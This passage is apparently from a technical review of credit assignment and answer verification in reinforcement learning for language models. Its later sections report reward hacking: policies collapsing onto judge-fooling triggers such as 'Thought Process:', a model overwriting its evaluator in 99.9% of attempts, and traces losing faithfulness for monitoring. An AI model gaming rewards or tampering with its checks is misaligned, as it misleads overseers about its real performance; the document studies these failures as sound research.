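The figures are averages over six mathematics and two code benchmarks. Reversing the sign of the scores lowered the smallest model's mathematics average to 25.5%, so the scores do contain useful information. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the main result for this model uses features from whichever of five layers did best on these same benchmarks. With the other four layers, the average was 36.7%, only 1.1 points above GRPO. For OLMo, switching from GRPO to the related algorithm GSPO raised the mathematics average to 41.7% without any step credit.

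Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect correctness. They had a larger model edit single steps in 424 rollouts, leaving the rest of each text unchanged. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing one raised it by 0.16. When the policy continued from the edited point, its success rate fell from 74% to 17% after an introduced error and rose from 15% to 32% after a fix.

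But the scores also vary with vocabulary. Features for words such as "volume", "radius" and "calculate" received the most credit, while "if", "so", "we" and punctuation received the least. In one wrong solution, "length", "area" and "pyramid" earned positive credit. An argument can depend on an "if" or a "so", so the low scores for these words reflect surface differences between right and wrong rollouts as much as what each step contributes. The researchers' analysis writes the expected effect of the scores as a gradient of the success rate, with questions weighted unequally, plus an error term, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

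The extra computation is small. Extracting features and comparing rollouts added 1.1 seconds to an 81-second GRPO step, though steps took 13% longer overall because the policy generated longer responses. Training the sparse autoencoder took another 8.1 GPU-hours, but this is done only once per model.

### Step scores when every attempt fails

Comparing right and wrong rollouts is impossible when all of them are wrong, as is usual on hard questions. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5B model earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and still earned none on 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO. On a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

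VeriGate brings in a process reward model for these groups only. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO and the step scores play no part. If every answer is wrong, VeriGate adds up the scores $r_{i,k}$ of each step and all later steps in the rollout, then normalizes the sums across the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad \hat A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

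Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in rollout $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model across six benchmarks. The method requires running a 7B scorer, nearly five times as large as the smaller policy, over every rollout in the all-wrong groups.

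Limiting the scorer to all-wrong groups prevents it from overruling a right answer. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a policy gains nothing from a habit that raises or rescales all the sums for a question equally. The proof does not cover padding an attempt with extra steps, which raises the sums unequally. If one failed rollout has four steps scored 0.9 and another has twelve scored 0.5, their first steps get sums of 3.6 and 6.0, so the longer attempt receives more credit despite its lower step scores. The process version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath could also reward extra steps, but only when they scored above average.

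The scorer is also least reliable on the harder collection, where VeriGate depends on it most. Its scores matched whether answers were correct fairly well on MATH, but on the harder collection it gave low scores to many solutions with correct answers.

### Long tasks with tools

Dividing credit is more important and harder when a model works as an agent that searches the web, runs programs or edits files. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Under uniform credit, one wrong command at turn 3 lowers the probability of dozens of sensible later actions. The RAGEN project found that agents trained on a single final reward can fall into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions whether or not they help.

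The methods for mathematics require going back to an earlier point in an attempt, which an agent often can't do. A website may have changed, a service may be refusing requests, and a sent message may be impossible to recall. A developer can sometimes restore a sandboxed computer, but this takes seconds to minutes. Nine continuations from each of the 63 intermediate points in a 64-turn attempt would require 567 restorations and about 37 million tokens. At a minute each, the restorations alone would take more than nine hours, unless many ran in parallel.

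An agent's actions are also difficult to judge one at a time. The value of a search query depends on what the search returns. An agent that calls a broken service may have made the best choice given what it knew, and a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. Zhang notes that most methods don't separate poor decisions from missing information.

One alternative is to train a value model on the agent's own attempts, adjusting each prediction towards the next one. AgentPRM, which uses this method, reported eight times better sample efficiency than a step scorer trained on sampled continuations. Another alternative is to review a finished attempt and judge which actions fit the result.

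### Hindsight credit

The idea behind hindsight credit is an application of Bayes' rule. For an action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)} = \frac{P(a \mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens a certain cabinet in 20% of all its attempts, but in 60% of its successful ones. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 3, so opening the cabinet triples the agent's chance of success. An action that is equally common in successes and in all attempts has a ratio of 1 and makes no difference. The numerator, the probability of the action given success, is difficult to estimate.

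Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the policy itself to assign credit to each action. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. HCAPO divides this hindsight score by the average score of all actions in the attempt and multiplies the ratio by the discounted final reward. It then normalizes the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. This requires an extra pass of the model over the attempt, but no new interaction with the environment.

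With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Spreading credit across neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

These are large gains, but HCAPO's ratio differs from the one in Bayes' rule. The correct denominator is the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. A language model computes this probability token by token as it writes the action, although Tan and colleagues call it intractable because there are so many possible actions. HCAPO instead divides by an average over actions, which favors predictable ones. Suppose an attempt contains a routine action with a probability of 0.9 both with and without hindsight, and a decisive one, opening the cabinet, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with hindsight.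 The correct ratios are 1 and 3. HCAPO divides both hindsight probabilities by their average of 0.75, which gives 1.2 for the routine action and 0.8 for the decisive one.

HCAPO also fixes neither fault of uniform credit. If a failed attempt earns a reward of 0, multiplying by any ratio still gives 0, so the sound actions before an error get no more credit than the error. In successful attempts, HCAPO sets negative hindsight terms to zero, so a mistake that the agent later corrects keeps its full positive credit. The method can only add credit to some actions in successful attempts. The results suggest that this helps, but not that the added credit goes to the actions that mattered.

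### When credit is a measured effect

Zhang offers a standard for deciding what a credit score means. It defines the effect of an action $a$ as a difference in expected reward,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{continue after } a) - R(\text{continue after } a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. If the alternative is the policy's own next choice, $\Delta$ is the advantage. With another alternative, such as doing nothing, the same action can have a different effect, so a claim about credit is incomplete until it names the comparison.

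Under Zhang's restored-state condition, an experimenter can measure this effect directly by restoring the state before the action, including any hidden state of the environment and the model, and running both actions from there. The two branches must afterwards use the same policy, time limit, check of the result and rules for randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. When the state cannot be restored, logged attempts can be enough, provided that both actions occur in comparable states and nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and the result. Otherwise, Zhang treats the score as a prediction or a proxy, which may still be useful for training.

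| Method | What it compares | Distance from a measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | continuations the policy actually writes from the same text | small for plain text, apart from recomputed internal state |
| SRPO | new endings from the same opening | measures whole endings, not single steps |
| SAEPO | features of right and wrong rollouts | runs no alternative step during training |
| VeriGate | scores from a learned step scorer | runs no alternative step |
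| HCAPO | the model's own view of actions after the fact | runs no alternative action |

Zhang gives an example in which even the sign of an action's effect is unknowable. A hidden coin flip puts a website into state 0 or state 1. The recorded text is the same in both cases, the agent's action always matches the hidden state, and every attempt succeeds. Two explanations fit this record equally well:

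| Hidden state | Observed action and reward | Reward for the other action, first explanation | Reward for the other action, second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1, reward 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | action 0, reward 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first explanation, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing action 1 has an average effect of +1/2. Under the second, the effect is −1/2. More attempts of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations, because in every recorded attempt, the action matches the state.

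The example requires an action that depends on something missing from the record. This can happen when the log leaves out an image or a memory the agent used, or when the attempts come from human users. It is less of a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the record contains everything the policy read and the policy chooses its action by fresh random sampling. Given the same text, the choice is independent of the hidden state, as in a randomized trial, so comparing the results of different actions gives their true average effects. In practice, a long text almost never occurs twice, so the comparison has to rely on similar texts instead of identical ones.

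### Finer credit or more rollouts

Zhang examined the full text of 42 papers to see how carefully they tested their new credit-assignment methods. The papers are not a random sample of the field. Forty compared the new method with one that gives credit to whole attempts, and 39 tested the effect of the credit mechanism separately. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget of the two methods, and another 21 partly matched them. Twenty-three gave some numerical measure of the new method's overhead.

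The evidence that gains were not due to chance was weaker. Only 10 of the 42 papers repeated the training with different random seeds, including one of the 15 papers on reasoning. Seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. Gains of one or two points from a single training run are therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

Zhang found no paper that systematically compares finer credit with more rollouts for the same computing budget. A rough calculation suggests how the comparison would turn out for fresh continuations. Suppose the uncertainty about the result resolves evenly over $H$ steps. Successive changes in value are uncorrelated, so the variance of the reward splits evenly among the steps, and the squared size of an exact step credit averages $1/H$ of that of the uniform weight. Estimating the values from $K$ continuations adds sampling error of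 about $1/K$ on the same scale. Compared with uniform credit, step credit therefore reduces the noise by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1/H + 1/K} = \frac{HK}{H+K},$$

while the amount of generated text grows by a factor of $1 + K(H-1)/2$. With ten steps and nine continuations, the noise falls by a factor of 4.7 and the text grows by a factor of 41.5. Spending the same text on ordinary rollouts would cut the noise 41.5-fold.

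This calculation understates how efficient continuations can be in some ways. They need no gradient computation, which accounts for a large part of the compute used to train on a rollout. If a single step decides the result, sampling only around that step takes much less compute than sampling everywhere. Restart methods also train on the continuations instead of discarding them. But the calculation casts doubt on Zhang's conjecture that finer credit becomes the better use of compute as attempts get longer, at least for fresh continuations. For large $H$, the noise reduction can't exceed $K$, while the compute required keeps rising. The conjecture is more plausible for methods that add little compute even on long attempts.

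The restart experiments lack a comparison with GRPO at equal running time. SRPO used the same number of rollouts as GRPO but took 1.5 times as long in the programming experiment, so a fair comparison would give GRPO about 12 rollouts per question instead of eight. When every answer in a group is wrong, the problem is a lack of successes rather than noise. If the policy solves a question once in a thousand attempts, even a large group rarely contains a success. A step scorer can provide a signal much sooner, if it is reliable on questions that hard.

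SAEPO comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. After 5.66 hours of training on one GPU, the smallest model solved 28.7% of its training problems with SAEPO and 22.2% with GRPO. SAEPO passed GRPO's final level within 1.35 hours. These times exclude the 8.1 hours spent on the sparse autoencoder. A developer who trains only one model could use those hours to run GRPO more than twice as long, and GRPO was still improving slowly when its run ended. SAEPO's advantage is more convincing for a developer who reuses the same autoencoder in many training runs.

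## 2025–2026: Wrong reasoning behind right answers

A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns a final-answer reward, and dividing that reward more finely among the steps does not help. Uesato and colleagues found many such solutions in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, several groups graded the reasoning of models trained with final-answer rewards, and others measured how often the answer checks fail.

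### Grading the traces of trained models

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4B Qwen3 model with final-answer rewards. Four annotators read the model's solutions that reached the right answer on four mathematics benchmarks, and sorted those with faulty reasoning into six types. The most common fault was skipping a necessary condition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it is not zero. Another was the "miracle step", where the right expression appears without any valid derivation. In one problem about pairs of functions, the model tries two pairs that fail, writes down the right pair without explanation, checks it only for $n = 1$ and concludes that it is the only solution.

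Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. Sixty-four random guesses would include the answer to an AIME problem 6.4% of the time.

For larger samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning, and its grades agreed well with those of human experts. The trained model found a sound solution to 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems within 1,024 attempts, 31.2 percentage points lower than when only the answers counted. Stronger models make the same mistakes less often. On 32 questions for which all of the 4B model's right answers had unsound reasoning, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary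 questions.

The previous study did not grade the model before training, so it can't show whether training made the reasoning better or worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32B Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. It used a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. An 8B model graded each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

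The starting model caught up with the trained one under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. Some of the starting model's correct answers over many attempts were therefore lucky. Yue and colleagues had found few lucky answers when they read solutions themselves, but only for six AIME problems. The two models differed little on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

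Wen and colleagues also explain why final-answer rewards can improve reasoning that they never examine. Let $p$ be the share of sound traces, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, GRPO gives sound and unsound traces average advantages of

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

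where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, these are +0.72 and −0.48. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

But the second figure is an average over every kind of unsound trace. A faulty shortcut that gives the right answer 70% of the time scores above this example's mean reward of 0.54 and gets an average advantage of +0.32, so training reinforces it along with the sound reasoning. Both effects appeared in the researchers' training run. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but many traces were still flawed after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time.

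Later training can reverse the improvement. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports scores on 50 hard problems at steps 40 and 100 of a training run, with a 27B Qwen model as the grader. Between those steps, the share of attempts with right answers rose from 11.36% to 13.79%, but the share that also had sound reasoning rose only from 9.01% to 9.57%. About three quarters of the late gain therefore came from unsound solutions, whereas much more of the early gain came from sound ones. By a stricter count, the untrained model found sound solutions to 5 of the 50 problems within 192 attempts, and the trained model found them for 26 at both steps. However, the untrained model already solved 25 in its long-reasoning mode, so training may mostly have brought that ability into the short mode.

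Logic problems with known proofs allow a more exact audit. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 right answers from a model trained only on final answers. Of about 89,000 statements in the traces, 94.6% followed logically, and 89.4% of the answers followed from earlier statements. For a model trained on written proofs, the corresponding figures were 98.2% and 97.7%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the audit also counted valid arguments that skipped steps as errors.

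By contrast, *FaithRL* (2026), which uses a language model to compare each sentence to a reference solution, reports no meaningful change in the share of faithful steps under GRPO. Final-answer training thus often improves reasoning, but unevenly, and the improvement can stop while accuracy is still rising.

### Errors in the check

An answer check can also grade the answer itself incorrectly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors, and the table gives some of the rates it collected.

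| Check | Right answers it rejects | Wrong answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, 500 MATH problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Rules, general science | 42% to 65% | not given |
| One mathematics reward model, artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers in unexpected forms, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *TinyV* (2025) traces many of these errors to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Rules can also accept wrong answers, and one checker accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more.

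These errors matter more as models improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, and that learned checkers are more accurate on fixed tests but easier for a policy to exploit. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong learned checker gave much better rewards than rules when answers were hard to compare, but the two worked about equally well on numerical competition answers. TinyV combines them by running a small model only when the rules reject an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

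Program tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program should do. An automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Adding tests does not always help, since 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote in the same study were defective and rejected the correct patch. The survey reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. About 20% of the step labels in PRM800K are also wrong.

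### When a wrong reward is harmless

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the rest of the text contains. Right answers then earn more than wrong ones by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

The baseline removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, leaving a difference of $J$ instead of the original 1. For the MATH problems in the table, $J$ is 0.90 with the rules and 0.50 with the language model. In theory, training still improves the model if $J$ is positive, but more slowly. If $J$ is 0, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

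Experiments with random errors mostly agree. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7B Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, where $J$ is only 0.2, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with just 30% reversed, so $J$ is not the only factor. At the same $J$, accepting wrong answers also does somewhat more harm than rejecting right ones.

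Checker errors that the policy can trigger at will are far more dangerous than random ones. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy learns to write a fixed trigger because the same text is rewarded every time, whereas random errors reward different text each time and their effects tend to cancel.

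Language models acting as judges have many such triggers. Some approve a response that consists only of a colon, or of an empty opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted inputs like these 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. When one group trained a policy against a vulnerable judge, about 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training a judge further on known triggers prevented this kind of collapse, but a new search found other phrases that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. These results support DeepSeek's decision to avoid learned rewards for reasoning in R1-Zero.

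A weak test suite is not always harmful. On one set of programming tasks, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the policy never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Why random rewards helped some models

The most puzzling results came from rewards with no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Before training, the model had solved 49.4% of them.

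| Reward of 1 for | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| a right answer | 29.1 points |
| the most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a coin flip | 21.4 points |
| an answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin flip usually didn't improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. It also helped Qwen much less on the 2025 AIME, which was released after the model's training data was collected. Rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed accuracy on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

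The researchers' first explanation was Qwen's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, around 90% contained code. This increase can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and using code every time would have added only 11.5.

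A coin-flip reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so its updates should cancel, yet it can still encourage habits. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one round of updates, but a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Training may therefore strengthen the methods the model already tends to use, which helps if those methods are good.

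Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They proved limits on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping does make outputs more predictable, but predictability alone did not improve accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards in some Llama models and in the reasoning model QwQ. They argue that random rewards do harm by favouring wrong answers over right ones, and that strong models suffer less because they write fewer wrong answers. This argument does not explain as well why strong models improve.

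A simpler possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without the full question. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems. When Wu and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its score before training.

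Memory can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems. They compared two OLMo models, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more specialized data had begun. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, running the training 16 times for each source of responses.

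| Source of the responses | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier model | later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later model | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later model | later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both learners received the same responses, so response quality can't explain the difference between them. The best results are not typical. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of mean gain, so the other 15 runs hardly improved on average. The last row shows a broader effect.

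The training prompts also matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen only when the prompts came from a narrow set of mathematics problems. The same kind of training ruined an OLMo model's performance on GSM8K, and a broad set of prompts damaged the OLMo model's general abilities.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but in all these accounts, what the model learned before reinforcement learning is important. A gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. This is a serious problem for the field because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

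### Training a grader for whole proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade complete proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians score proofs that an earlier model had written. A rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. For each proof, the grader wrote an analysis and a score $s'$, and received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' score.

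Rewarding a grader for giving proofs the right score has the same weakness as a final-answer reward, because the grader could score a flawed proof correctly while inventing errors. The team therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without loss of scoring accuracy. These quality figures may overstate the improvement, because they came from the second grader, whose judgments were also used in the reward.

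The proof writer also had to assess its own work. When its output had the required format, its reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless. The writer earns 0.24 if it admits this and explains the errors accurately, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

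As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. The team sampled many analyses of each new proof and had the second grader check the errors reported in them. If the second grader confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a score of 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced all human labels.

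The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search that generated, checked and revised many proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grader. The reward comes only once, as with an answer check, but it depends on the argument as well as the conclusion.

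### Formal proofs

Like a final-answer reward, a formal proof checker such as Lean gives one verdict at the end, but it also verifies every inference along the way. A proof with a single gap fails, however persuasively it is written, so there are no false positives within the proof itself.

The remaining weakness is that Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. If someone translated the egg problem as "the farmer fills some whole number of boxes", a valid proof would not show whether the answer was right. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. In a system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of accepted answers were right.

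Even an imperfect translation can provide a useful reward. The same system chose an answer by voting among the policy's outputs, then checked it with Lean, without using a reference answer. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training on the true answers.

### Scoring guides for each question

For problems that are hard to translate into formal language, a developer can write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each question. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rubrics that required, for example, a check of every condition and a clear link between steps. They trained a 4B model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used that score as the reward instead of the final-answer check.

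The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with the final-answer reward to 62.6% with the guides. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out its reasoning in more detail. Gemini wrote the guides, scored the training examples and graded the final results, so the policy may have learned to score well with Gemini. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favoured the newly trained model.

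Scoring guides can also be used to reward open-ended work, such as medical advice, where a judge marks which criteria a response meets. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a weak judge marked 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet scientific criteria as met. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

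A stronger judge prevented this growth, but judges who compared responses without a guide still preferred the untrained model's response for 78.4% of prompts. Even if the judge is more accurate, a policy can satisfy every item on a list while neglecting qualities the list omits.

### The safety case for approving steps

Lightman and colleagues considered step supervision safer than final-answer rewards, which may favour strategies that people do not understand or encourage the model to tamper with the measurement. If a reviewer must approve every rewarded step, they have a chance to reject such a strategy even when it would score highly.

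Small experiments show that models can learn to tamper with their evaluation. When Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, it eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the tasks properly. In a similar test, two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. Whether this happens depends on the model and on how easily it can earn the reward by solving the tasks properly.

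Step approval limits this problem only if the approval is reliable. A policy trained against a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, can learn what the PRM rewards instead of learning to reason better. In one experiment with GRPO, 43% of the gain in a PRM's score disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions. The VeriGate team, which used PRM scores only when every attempt had failed, found that a 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when those scores became the main reward. Human reviewers would be harder to fool but much too slow for millions of rollouts, and they could reject correct methods they don't recognize.

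### Does rewarding the trace make it less honest?

The argument against rewarding reasoning traces is that doing so could make them less useful for monitoring. Developers hope to notice bad intentions or errors by reading a model's reasoning. If training rewards traces that look acceptable, the model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer. A final-answer reward does not directly encourage this, so some bad reasoning may remain visible.

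But an unrewarded trace need not be an accurate record either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested traces before and after final-answer training on 40 tasks, mainly with a 3B Qwen model. Their first measure is how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace after each token $k$, forced the model to answer, and compared $p_k$, the probability of its eventual answer, with the probability $p_T$ after the full trace:

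$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason. The other measure is whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, can reach the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning trace in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the trace alone was less sufficient for reaching the answer in 17. Dependence and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In a task about transforming matrices, for example, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

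This seems to happen because the model did not need the reasoning. On tasks that ended with low scores on both measures, a copy trained to answer immediately did about 5 points better on average than one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave 18 points higher accuracy. The results may therefore be weak evidence about hard problems that a model can't solve without reasoning. The first measure can also understate the importance of a trace. If a model derives its answer in the first tenth of the text and spends the rest checking it, most of the terms in the average are close to zero, even though the answer came from the reasoning.

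Yu and colleagues then rewarded the traces directly, adding either measure to the final-answer reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could have raised the second measure by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained after the researchers removed the copied text. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked explanations before reinforcement learning also helped. On eight tasks with poor traces, it raised final accuracy from about 30% to at least 50%.

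*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding answers for depending on the reasoning trace did not make traces more faithful than rewarding accuracy did. The dependence reward measured the effect of disturbing the trace, and most of that effect came from the trace's format. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by relying on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text contained. Runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so comparing single runs would have shown little.

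Both experiments measured whether ordinary answers depend on the written reasoning, and neither tested a model that had a reason to conceal its reasoning. Monitoring needs that dependence, but it isn't enough, because a model can use every line of its trace and still leave out a consideration that influenced its answer.
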